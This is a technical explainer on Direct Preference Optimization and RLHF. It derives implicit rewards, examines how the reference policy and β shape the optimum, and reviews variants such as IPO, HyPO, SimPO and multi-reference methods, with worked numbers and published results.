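For a real language model, Z sums over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it. Developers who fit a reward first therefore use reinforcement learning to approach π* by sampling.

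### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β·log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β·log Z.

In the example the log-ratios are 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77, and adding log Z = 0.77 returns the rewards 2, 1 and 0. Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so β·log Z is a prompt shift, and it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference of two rewards:

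P(A over B) = σ( β·log( π*(A)/π_ref(A) ) − β·log( π*(B)/π_ref(B) ) ).

With the example's numbers this is σ(1.23 − 0.23) = 0.73, as before. DPO puts a trainable policy π in place of π* and minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

L(π) = − Σᵢ log σ( β·log( π(wᵢ)/π_ref(wᵢ) ) − β·log( π(lᵢ)/π_ref(lᵢ) ) ),

where wᵢ is the chosen response and lᵢ the rejected one. The quantity β·log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. Computing the loss for a pair takes only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the two policies. Training normally starts with π equal to π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero, every predicted probability is one half, and each label costs log 2, or 0.69.

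The training steps closely resemble those of reward fitting. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score θ(y), and the policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ(y). The difference between two responses' log-probabilities then equals the difference between their scores. Each label therefore moves the two scores as it would move two fitted rewards, except that the weight (1 minus the predicted probability of the choice) is multiplied by β.

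The same substitution works for rankings, because a prompt shift also cancels in the Plackett-Luce formula. For a ranking of K responses from best to worst, and with ρ(y) standing for π(y)/π_ref(y),

P(y₁, …, y_K) = ∏ᵢ ρ(yᵢ)^β / ( ρ(yᵢ)^β + ρ(yᵢ₊₁)^β + … + ρ(y_K)^β ).

The DPO loss for rankings is minus the logarithm of this probability, summed over the recorded rankings. In the example, the three ratios are 3.43, 1.26 and 0.46. The ranking A, B, C has probability 3.43/5.16 × 1.26/1.73 = 0.486, the same as the probability computed from the rewards.

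*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) shows that the gradient of the loss is zero at π* when annotators follow Bradley-Terry, but leaves open whether another policy might have a lower loss. The decomposition of the average loss in the previous section shows that no policy does, provided the policy is fully flexible, meaning that it can give the responses any set of positive probabilities. This is because the fitted choice probabilities at π* equal the annotators' own.

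### One reward of this form in every class

Rewards that differ by a prompt shift predict the same choices and favour the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can express every class of these equivalent rewards, even though an implicit reward has to come from a policy whose probabilities sum to 1. If π_ref gives every response a positive probability, each class contains exactly one reward of the form β·log(π/π_ref).

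To find that member, take any reward in the class and subtract β·log Z. By the formula above, the result is β·log(π*/π_ref).

To see that there is only one, suppose that two policies π and π′ gave implicit rewards differing by a shift f. Then π′(y) = π(y)·e^(f/β) for every response. Summing both sides over the responses gives 1 = e^(f/β), so f = 0 and π′ = π.

DPO therefore uses another convention to fix the level of a reward, requiring the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy to equal 1. This convention still allows every set of preference probabilities that Bradley-Terry allows. But it makes the zero point depend on π_ref and β, so the same response can have a different implicit reward after training against a different reference policy, even if the annotators' choices are the same.

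### What the comparisons fix and what the reference policy adds

The table below keeps the annotators as they are and changes only the reference policy and the KL weight.

| Reference policy (A, B, C) | β | Optimal policy | Implicit rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 1 | 0.343, 0.379, 0.279 | 1.23, 0.23, −0.77 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 2 | 0.199, 0.362, 0.439 | 1.38, 0.38, −0.62 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.660, 0.268, 0.072 | 0.94, −0.06, −1.06 |
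| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.69, −0.31, −1.31 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 0.829, 0.152, 0.019 | 0.32, −0.68, −1.68 |

In every row A's implicit reward is 1 above B's, and B's is 1 above C's. With a fully flexible policy and enough labels on every pair, the comparisons fix these differences whatever the reference policy is. The policy that carries the differences changes from row to row, because it has to combine them with π_ref:

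π*(A)/π*(B) = ( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

In the first row, annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, yet the optimal policy generates B slightly more often than A. The reference policy makes A a third as likely as B, and the reward multiplies that ratio by 2.72, giving 0.91. With this reference policy, A becomes more likely than B only if β is below 1/log 3, which is also about 0.91.

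A policy's probabilities are therefore not choice probabilities, although the two are equal in the fourth row, where the reference policy is uniform and β is 1. In that row, the probability π* gives each response is the probability that an annotator following Luce's rule would pick it from all three.

### Responses that no one compared

The conclusion depends on the comparisons covering every response. If annotators compare only A and B, the DPO loss fixes the ratio of π(A) to π(B) at 0.91 but doesn't constrain π(C). The policies (0.343, 0.379, 0.279), (0.475, 0.525, 0) and (0.048, 0.052, 0.9) all have the same loss, although the last one gives C, the stock phrase, nine times in ten. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that, with unlimited data, the policy that minimises the DPO loss matches π* up to a constant factor on the responses the data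 cover. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) has an example in which one solution gives half its probability to a response with a true reward of zero.

Reward fitting doesn't determine C's reward from these comparisons either, but the second stage of the older route limits the effect. The reward network still outputs some reward for C, and π* adjusts C's reference probability according to that guess. If the guess is moderate, C's probability stays fairly close to its reference value. Reinforcement learning also computes the penalty on texts the policy has generated, so drifting towards C increases the penalty during training. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses this difference to explain why DPO, unlike the reinforcement learning route, may produce responses that have zero probability under π_ref. It proves that without full coverage DPO can't guarantee any level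 of performance on the penalised objective.

### Reaching the same formula without a penalty

The log-ratio can also come from the way a developer assembles the data. When the chosen and rejected responses come independently from separate sources, with probabilities p₊ and p₋, the fitted reward is log(p₊/p₋), as the previous section showed. Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × ( p₊(y)/p₋(y) )^(1/β).

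*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) studies the minimiser of the DPO loss without assuming Bradley-Terry, and likewise finds that DPO shifts probability towards responses that are more common among the chosen responses than the rejected ones. In the earlier example, where the reference policy supplied the rejected responses and a better writer the chosen ones, DPO at β = 1 reproduces the better writer's probabilities exactly. At β = 0.5 it overshoots and gives A a probability of 0.65, nearly twice the writer's 0.34.

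*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that DPO and RLHF may converge to very different policies. This can happen if the reward used in RLHF comes from other data or from human judgement. But a flexible reward model fitted to the same pairs would learn the same log(p₊/p₋) and lead to the same policy.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work backwards from a given target policy. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference policy and ask where the rejected ones should come from if training is to end at the target. They find that the source should be a policy proportional to π_ref × (π_ref/target)^β. For the target (0.343, 0.379, 0.279) at β = 1, this gives probabilities of 0.019, 0.152 and 0.829. In effect, DPO repeats the step from the rejected source to the reference policy, in the same direction. They prove that under this condition β·log(π/π_ref),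 plus any constant, is the only reward formula for which fitting the preferences recovers the target. In their synthetic test, DPO came closer to the target than four rival losses. Few real datasets have a rejected source chosen in this way, so the result explains why the log-ratio is a natural form more than it predicts what training will produce.

### Must the optimal policy rank the preferred response first?

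*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every preferred response more probability than the rejected one. The usual claim that the two objectives are the same omits this condition. The running example violates it, since π* gives B more probability than A.

Yang and colleagues start from the policy's own log-odds, log π(A) − log π(B). By the formula for π*, the optimal policy's log-odds equal the reference policy's plus (r(A) − r(B))/β, which here is −1.10 + 1 = −0.10. If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, the reward difference can't offset this, and RLHF ends with a policy that still favours the rejected response. But the DPO loss on a label for A over B keeps falling as the log-odds rise. Yang and colleagues infer that DPO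 pushes the log-odds up without limit and so has a different goal from RLHF. They also define an undesirable region, the set of policies that still favour the rejected response but by less than the reference policy does. They say DPO can get trapped there with a low loss, because the gradient weakens as the log-odds rise towards zero.

The derivation of DPO doesn't need their condition. Taking a logarithm, rearranging and subtracting are valid whichever response π* favours, and they accept in an appendix that the substitution holds regardless. Their case for different objectives therefore depends on the claim that DPO would push the policy beyond π*, and in proving that claim they count labels in only one direction.

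Under Bradley-Terry, 27% of the labels on this pair favour B. Suppose we adjust π* so that the implicit gap between A and B rises from 1 to 1.2. The loss on each label for A falls from 0.313 to 0.263, which is the improvement that Yang and colleagues calculate. But the loss on each label for B rises from 1.313 to 1.463, and the average loss, weighted by how often each label occurs, rises from 0.582 to 0.586. The proof also doesn't use the violated condition at this step. If the calculation were right, DPO would move away from π* even when π* ranks every preferred response first, which contradicts the other half of their theorem.

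When all the labels on a pair agree, DPO increases the policy's preference for the chosen response without limit. But a flexible reward fitted to those labels also grows without limit, and so does the preference of the policy optimised against it. The contrast in the paper comes from giving RLHF the true reward while DPO has only the recorded labels. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) compares the two fairly, by fitting RLHF's reward to the same labels, and shows that if the reward loss has a minimiser, the best policy for that fitted reward also minimises the DPO loss. The proof relies on each reward having the same loss as the policy it leads to, and on every policy coming from some reward. It needs no assumption about which response ranks first.

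The undesirable region contains π*. The optimal log-odds of −0.10 lie between the reference policy's −1.10 and zero, so a policy in the region may have found the best trade-off between reward and penalty. The weight on a label for A is 0.5 at the start of training, whatever the reference policy, and 0.27 at π*. Labels for B have a weight of 0.73 at π* but are rarer, so the gradients from the two kinds of label cancel. A weaker gradient on labels for A is therefore not a sign that the policy is trapped.

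Neither DPO nor RLHF guarantees that a well-trained policy will write the preferred response more often than the rejected one, though a developer may assume so. Yang and colleagues tested this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on a public preference dataset at β = 0.1, and found that it failed for 45.5% of pairs. The reference policy's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward added only 0.20 on average.

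However, the reward figure looks too small. It implies an average reward gap of 0.02, at which annotators would pick the better response only 50.5% of the time, so the scores were probably not on the log-odds scale that Bradley-Terry requires. If the average gap were 2 and the reference log-odds were roughly normal, the failure rate would be closer to 30%, which is still large.

It is less clear that such a failure is harmful. A policy might spread 90% of its probability over 900 wordings of a clear explanation and give 1% to one stock phrase. Each of those wordings would then be, on average, a tenth as likely as the stock phrase, even though the policy would give a clear explanation 90% of the time.

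Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds to the objective a bonus for raising the log-odds of preferred responses. To test it, they worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses in 20% to 40% of the data, then trained on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 15% to 17% and CPO's was 24% to 28%. This is good evidence that a poor reference policy harms DPO and that changing the objective can help. It doesn't show that RLHF would have done better, because they didn't train an RLHF policy from the same starting points. A stricter version of their method requires the policy to favour the chosen response in every recorded pair, which is impossible if two annotators disagree about the same pair.

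DPO and RLHF can still give different results for other reasons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the policy is too limited to represent the reward, DPO can lower the expected reward even with unlimited Bradley-Terry data.

### Other measures of distance from the reference policy

The logarithm in the implicit reward comes from the KL penalty, and a different penalty gives a different formula. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, work this out for f-divergences, a family of measures of the form

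D(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y)·f(u(y)), where u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y)

and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u·log u gives the usual penalty, which they call reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two policies, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence treats them symmetrically.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. For responses with positive probability, this means that r(y) − β·f′(u(y)) has the same value for all of them, where f′ is the slope of f. So

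r(y) = β·f′( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + a constant for the prompt,

and the constant cancels in Bradley-Terry just as β·log Z did. Wang and colleagues point out that a more obvious derivation leaves Z multiplying the ratio inside f′, where it cancels only for reverse KL, because only a logarithm turns the multiplication into an added constant. Treating the constant as an added term from the start avoids the problem.

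| Divergence | Implicit reward | Optimal policy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | β·log u | 0.343, 0.379, 0.279 |
| Jensen-Shannon | β·log( 2u/(1 + u) ) | 0.773, 0.145, 0.082 |
| Forward KL | −β/u | 0.480, 0.248, 0.272 |
| Chi-squared | 2β(u − 1) | 0.175, 0.375, 0.450 |

All four policies correspond to the same reward differences, although they distribute probability differently. A KL weight of 1 doesn't represent the same strength under each penalty, so the rows don't compare the penalties fairly. Under forward KL, the policy produces A most often but produces C more often than B, even though annotators prefer B to C.

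The formula fails if the optimal policy gives some response a probability of exactly zero. Wang and colleagues therefore require f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. For the first three divergences in the table, the slope falls without limit as u approaches zero, so the optimal policy never rules out a response entirely. The chi-squared penalty has a finite slope at zero. At β = 0.2 its optimal policy in the example is (0.4375, 0.5625, 0), and the formula gives a reward gap between B and C of 0.75 instead of 1. Any reward for C below 0.25 would have produced the same policy, so C's exact reward can't be recovered from it. Total variation, another common measure, fails because its slope takes only two values, which aren't enough to recover the size of a reward.

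Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue with each permitted penalty. Reverse KL had the highest accuracy, at 67.2%, and the least varied responses. Jensen-Shannon was close to it on both measures, with an accuracy of 66.8%. Forward KL gave the most varied responses but an accuracy of only 54.3%. If accuracy means the share of test pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly, a fully flexible policy with unlimited labels should score the same under all three penalties. The gap would then come from limits of the network, the data or the training, and the choice of penalty can reduce or worsen the effects of those limits.

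## Choosing the reference policy and how strongly it holds

The comparisons don't determine the reference policy or the KL weight β, so a developer has to choose both. The usual reference is the supervised model that generated the compared responses. Some developers instead use a model tuned on the preferred responses, a stronger model, a reference that changes during training, several references at once, or no reference.

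### Two ways to loosen the anchor

In the running example, with the reference policy (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the best response, A, only 34% of the time. A developer who wants A more often can lower β or change the reference. Halving β gives (0.660, 0.268, 0.072). Switching to a uniform reference while keeping β at 1 gives (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

These policies are nearly the same, but lowering β and making the reference uniform have different effects. Lowering β increases the reward's contribution to the policy's log-odds and leaves the reference's contribution unchanged. If annotators liked all three responses equally, the policy with the original reference would assign them probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) at every β, while the policy with the uniform reference would assign each a third. A lower β therefore lets a smaller reward gap override the reference, but no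 value of β removes the reference's influence on equally good responses.

### The supervised model and a substitute for it

The supervised model is a natural reference when it also generated the compared responses, because the penalty then keeps the policy's outputs close to those responses. Staying close to the supervised model also preserves its fluency.

A developer who downloads someone else's comparisons may not have the model that wrote the responses. Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the source of the data, but it uses the labels twice, first to shift the reference and then to shift the policy away from it. In the example, suppose the unavailable model had probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and supplied the pairs. The preferred responses would then be A, B and C with probabilities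 0.28, 0.52 and 0.21. DPO at β = 1 ends at (0.56, 0.38, 0.06) with these probabilities as the reference, compared with (0.34, 0.38, 0.28) with the original model. A value of β that suited the original model may therefore be too small for the substitute.

### How low β can go

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested a range of β values on two 7-billion-parameter supervised models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. Each model served as its own reference. The training data were about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with quality scores from GPT-4. The table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 also judges, and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one.

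| β | Mistral win rate | Mistral pairs in order | Tulu 2 win rate | Tulu 2 pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

Earlier projects had trained both models at β = 0.1. A smaller value worked better, but the best setting was close to the point of failure, especially for Tulu 2. The share of pairs ranked correctly kept rising after answer quality had begun to fall. A developer who chose β by that share would have picked the worst setting for both models.

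Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens. At small β, the trained Mistral model gave a few tokens very different probabilities from the reference. The log-probability of some fell by about 10 on average, which makes them roughly 22,000 times less likely. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response was the most affected, and the models trained at small β generally wrote longer answers. A penalty on whole responses doesn't stop the policy from drastically changing the probabilities of a few tokens.

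The best values of β in this study may not carry over to other data, because they depend on the scale of the labels and the length of training. GPT-4 also supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, so the best β may partly reflect how far a model can safely move towards GPT-4's preferences.

### When all the labels on a pair agree

A larger β normally keeps the policy closer to the reference, but this fails when all the labels on a pair agree, because the fitted reward gap then has no upper limit. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) points out that dividing an infinite gap by β leaves it infinite. If annotators always prefer A to B, the optimal policy therefore never produces B, whatever β is.

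DPO moves the policy towards this outcome gradually. In the example, where the reference makes A a third as likely as B, a policy trained at β = 1 makes A 33 times as likely as B when its implied preference probability reaches 0.99, and 333 times as likely at 0.999. Doubling β lowers these ratios to 3.3 and 10.5, but the ratio still grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. β controls how far the policy has moved at a given stage of training, but only stopping the training limits how far it finally moves.

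Small samples often look unanimous even when people disagree. If annotators pick A 80% of the time, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the same problem in datasets that record one choice per prompt, where it is tempting to treat the preference as certain. Because a network uses the same weights for all pairs, conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit how large the reward gaps become. This effect is much weaker in a model large enough to memorise its training labels.

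#### A squared loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, which grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), sets a response's reward to its probability of beating a response drawn from the pool of compared responses. This probability is called the Borda score and lies between 0 and 1. The policy maximises its average reward minus the usual KL penalty.

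Write h(A, B) for the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of A over B above the reference policy's. IPO's loss follows in three steps:

1. The optimal-policy formula, with Borda scores as rewards, gives h(A, B) = (Borda(A) − Borda(B))/β. A squared loss on the difference between the two sides has its minimum at this policy.
2. The Borda scores are unknown, so the method replaces their difference with the recorded label, which is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this changes the loss only by a constant when both responses come independently from the same pool.
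3. Each comparison counts in both orders. If A won, the two terms are (h − 1/β)² and h², and their sum is 2(h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant.

The loss to minimise is therefore

L(π) = Σᵢ ( h(wᵢ, lᵢ) − 1/(2β) )².

Each label pulls the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one towards a point 1/(2β) above the reference, and pulls them back if they go further. If annotators compare only A and B, and a share p of the labels favours A, the loss is lowest when the log-odds of A over B are h = (2p − 1)/(2β) above the reference. The table compares this with the DPO solution.

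| Labels for A | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.23 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.5 | no limit | 5 |

The same β imposes a much stronger penalty under IPO than under the ordinary objective. With all three responses in the pool and β = 0.1, IPO's optimal policy in the example is (0.63, 0.31, 0.07), close to what the ordinary objective gives at β = 0.5. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* shows that the IPO loss becomes ordinary linear regression for policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. The solution has an exact formula in which β only rescales the weights.

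A finite target has drawbacks. A single label sets the same target whether an excellent answer is compared with nonsense or two answers are nearly tied, so only repeated labels or generalisation can distinguish the two cases. Because IPO's targets are based on Borda scores, its optimum depends on the pool of compared responses even when the Bradley-Terry model is true. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that, even at zero loss, the policy still favours the rejected response if the reference policy's log-odds favour it by more than 1/(2β). If all labels favoured A over B in the example, β would have to be below about 0.46 to reverse the reference's order.

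IPO also doesn't limit the probability that a policy gives to responses no one has compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the best policy is unique only if the pool contains every response that the reference policy can give. *The Importance of Online Data* shows that, without that coverage, a policy can minimise IPO's loss and still have unbounded divergence from the reference.

#### Why a reward model often helps

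Fitting a separate reward doesn't remove the problem in principle, but in practice, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits unanimous labels. Suppose a penalty on large rewards holds the gap at 3.7 after 20 unanimous labels for A over B. At β = 1 the optimal policy then makes A 13 times as likely as B, and raising β lowers that ratio further. The reward model turns the labels into finite gaps before β applies. DPO fits the labels and the policy in one step, so it has no separate place to limit the gaps.

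Fisch and colleagues bring this protection into direct training in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024). They first fit a reward model r, then train the policy to reproduce its gaps with the loss

( r(A) − r(B) − β·h(A, B) )².

The target for h is (r(A) − r(B))/β, so an obvious preference gets a larger target than a near-tie, whereas IPO gives both the same target. Training needs no reinforcement learning loop. A further proposal is to train against several reward models, since any one of them may be wrong. The weighted labels in *Ministral 3* have a similar effect, because the reward model's estimated probabilities also set finite targets. Both methods pass on the reward model's mistakes, so they work best when the reward model has learned from many related comparisons and not just memorised its labels.

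### When the reference favours the rejected response

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call a pair pessimistic when the reference policy favours the rejected response. Like Yang and colleagues, they argue that DPO stops learning from such pairs too early. Suppose the log-odds for the chosen response are −3 under the reference policy and have risen to −1 under the policy being trained. The policy being trained still favours the rejected response, but at β = 1 the weight on this pair has fallen to 0.12. Without a reference, it would be 0.73.

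Choosing a better reference reduces the number of pessimistic pairs only slightly. Yuan and colleagues measured three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, and about 45% of pairs were pessimistic even for a version that had already had preference training. Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces the reference policy's log-odds with zero whenever they favour the rejected response. On all other pairs it is the same as DPO.

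Yuan and colleagues describe this as removing a misleading signal, but it also changes which policy minimises the loss. In the example, the reference's log-odds for A over B are −1.10. HyPO drops them when the label favours A and keeps them when it favours B. If 73% of labels favour A and β = 1, HyPO's loss is lowest when the policy makes A 2.1 times as likely as B. The ratio would be 0.91 with DPO and 2.7 with no reference. If the labels split evenly, HyPO keeps half of the reference's log-odds. It therefore weakens the reference's influence on pairs where the reference and the majority disagree.

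This seems to help in practice. With the same supervised Llama-3-8B starting model and the same settings, HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. The policy also ordered 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, up from 55.9%. Yuan and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but for a version that uses a better reference and adds a fixed margin to the loss. On AlpacaEval 2 with two Llama-3 models, that version's advantage over DPO averaged 8.9 points, or about 4.7 without the two additions.

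The head-to-head comparison used a single configuration, so it doesn't show whether DPO with a smaller β would have done as well. Yuan and colleagues concede that HyPO may amplify errors when the label is wrong and the reference policy correctly ranks the other response higher. A single label isn't enough to tell that case from one where the reference policy is wrong.

### Stronger, updated and multiple references

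The reference can be a different model from the one that training starts from. Liu and colleagues also trained their two models against stronger references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.6% and 34.4% on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the best win rate across the β values they tried.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
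|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.6% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tulu 2 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

Each model did best with a stronger reference from its own family, although the gain for Tulu 2 was small. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be similar enough to the model being trained. They acknowledge having no good measure of similarity, and two models and two references are too few to establish a rule.

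Each model needed a β of 1 with the reference that suited it best, but only 0.01 or 0.02 when it was its own reference. This may be because DPO with a stronger model as the reference partly teaches the policy to imitate that model. When β is large, the loss is lowest where the policy's log-odds on each pair nearly equal the reference's. A policy that starts as the reference therefore stays close to its starting point, while one that starts from a weaker model moves towards the reference. The best Mistral result, 20.3%, is just below the reference's own score.

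Another option is to update the reference during training. If DPO reaches its optimum, the developer makes that policy the new reference and trains again on the same labels, the second optimum is

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y)·e^(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y)·e^(2r(y)/β).

One complete update of the reference thus has the same effect as halving β, and in the example it produces the probabilities (0.660, 0.268, 0.072). Repeated updates would eventually stop the reference from constraining the policy. Trust-Region DPO, which updates the reference during training, outscored DPO in all four settings that Yuan and colleagues tested on AlpacaEval 2. With the supervised Llama-3-8B model, its length-corrected win rate was 31.8%, compared with 24.3% for DPO. The gap was smaller with Mistral-7B-Instruct, at 36.5% compared with 35.1%.

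Using several references could in theory combine their strengths. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) examines Multi-Reference Preference Optimization, which penalises a weighted sum of KL divergences from K models with weights αₖ. The existing method approximates the solution by using the weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities as a combined reference. However, the exact solution is easy to derive. The weighted sum equals E[log π(y) − Σ αₖ·log πₖ(y)], so the exact combined reference is proportional to the geometric mean, ∏ πₖ(y)^αₖ. The difference matters for long texts, where the models' probabilities may differ by many orders of magnitude. The harmonic mean then stays close to the lowest probability, so a low probability from a single model can nearly rule out a response.

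Wu and Echarghaoui tested old and new ways of setting the weights, using a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and seven references of up to 14 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets and measured how often the policy gave the chosen response a higher probability per token. On SafeRLHF, ordinary DPO with a single reference beat every combination for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, one combination did better than any single reference, but the difference was within wide error bars. The paper also lists that combination's weighting among those that failed to train on UltraFeedback.

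Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference is mainly a check on grammatical coherence and that the choice among single references matters little. That conflicts with the results for Tulu 2, where a poorly matched reference left the model worse than before training. However, the two studies measure different things. Wu and Echarghaoui tested how well models order held-out pairs and didn't evaluate any generated text. The sweep over β showed that this ordering is a weak guide to the quality of generated answers.

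### Training without a reference

Dropping the reference saves memory and computation, since training no longer needs a second model's probabilities. It also makes the loss depend on the probabilities that the policy uses when it generates text. In the simplest version, the reference terms disappear from the DPO loss:

L(π) = − Σᵢ log σ( β·log π(wᵢ) − β·log π(lᵢ) ).

Removing the reference term from the DPO loss is equivalent to using a uniform reference, whose log-probabilities are the same for every response and cancel. Liu and colleagues prove that the corresponding objective is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises E[r] + β·H(π), where the entropy H(π) = −Σ π(y)·log π(y) measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. For n possible responses, KL(π ‖ uniform) = log n − H(π), so penalising divergence from the uniform reference is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

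A uniform reference is harmless with three sensible responses, but most strings of tokens are nonsense. Suppose there are 100 sensible responses and 10,000 nonsensical ones, and annotators would pick a sensible response over a nonsensical one 99.3% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 5. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the optimal policy produces nonsense 40% of the time. In real text, nonsensical strings outnumber sensible ones by far more than 100 to 1. Training on a fixed set of pairs usually avoids producing so much nonsense because it starts from a supervised model and stops early, so the policy stays close to that model even though the loss has no term that penalizes moving away from it.

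The best-known methods add something in place of the reference:

- Contrastive Preference Optimization, which shares the abbreviation CPO with the constrained method discussed earlier, adds a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen responses. This pulls the policy towards the text in the dataset.
- ORPO also adds a likelihood term, and it compares the odds π/(1 − π) of the two responses instead of their probabilities.
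- SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens and requires the chosen response to win by a fixed margin γ.

With |y| for the length of a response and b for a scale factor, SimPO's loss on one label is

− log σ( b·log π(w)/|w| − b·log π(l)/|l| − γ ).

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of the SimPO loss from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that the length division and the margin are practical additions that don't follow from the derivation. Because of these additions, using SimPO isn't equivalent to assuming a uniform reference. The normalising constant would otherwise cancel between two responses, but dividing each log-probability by its response's length prevents this when the lengths differ. No reference policy can reproduce the margin, because a reference that favours A over B by γ must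 favour B over A by −γ, whereas SimPO requires a margin of γ for whichever response won. With the margin, the formula resembles the Rao-Kupper model of ties, and the fitted gaps are wider. If 73% of labels favour A and γ = 1, the gap that minimises the loss is 1.65, compared with 1 without the margin.

#### How well these methods work

Liu and colleagues compared the bare loss with DPO on the Mistral model, choosing the best β for each. DPO scored 16.3% with answers averaging 359 tokens, and the bare loss scored 12.8% with answers averaging 745. The bare loss did best at β = 100, where it is close to zero once the chosen response is even slightly more probable than the rejected one, so training mostly affects pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. They also note that ORPO scores 14.7% in a comparable setting, which beats DPO at β = 0.1 but not at 0.01. A method without a reference can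 therefore look better than DPO simply because DPO's β was not tuned.

SimPO is stronger evidence for dropping the reference policy. Yuan and colleagues tried β values of 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO, and SimPO had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO in all four main settings, for example 30.7% against 24.3% for the supervised Llama-3-8B model. SimPO's length normalisation and target margin seem to make up for much of what the reference-free loss lacks without them, at least on a fixed dataset.

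Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus can also replace the KL penalty when the policy generates new text during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, dividing the bonus by length, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with a KL penalty works well, all the models with an entropy bonus began to exploit the reward model. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model improved steadily, but it did just as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its supervised starting point at any setting, even at a twentieth of the original rate.

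As the policy moves away from the reference, the KL penalty grows and pushes it back. The entropy bonus for a response instead grows as the policy makes that response less likely, so it can reward text just for being strange. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether this explains the exploitation by reversing the sign of the bonus. The reversal stopped the exploitation in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, so the entropy term is probably only part of the cause. They ran each configuration once, on one task, so the differences between model sizes are less reliable than the overall contrast with the KL penalty.

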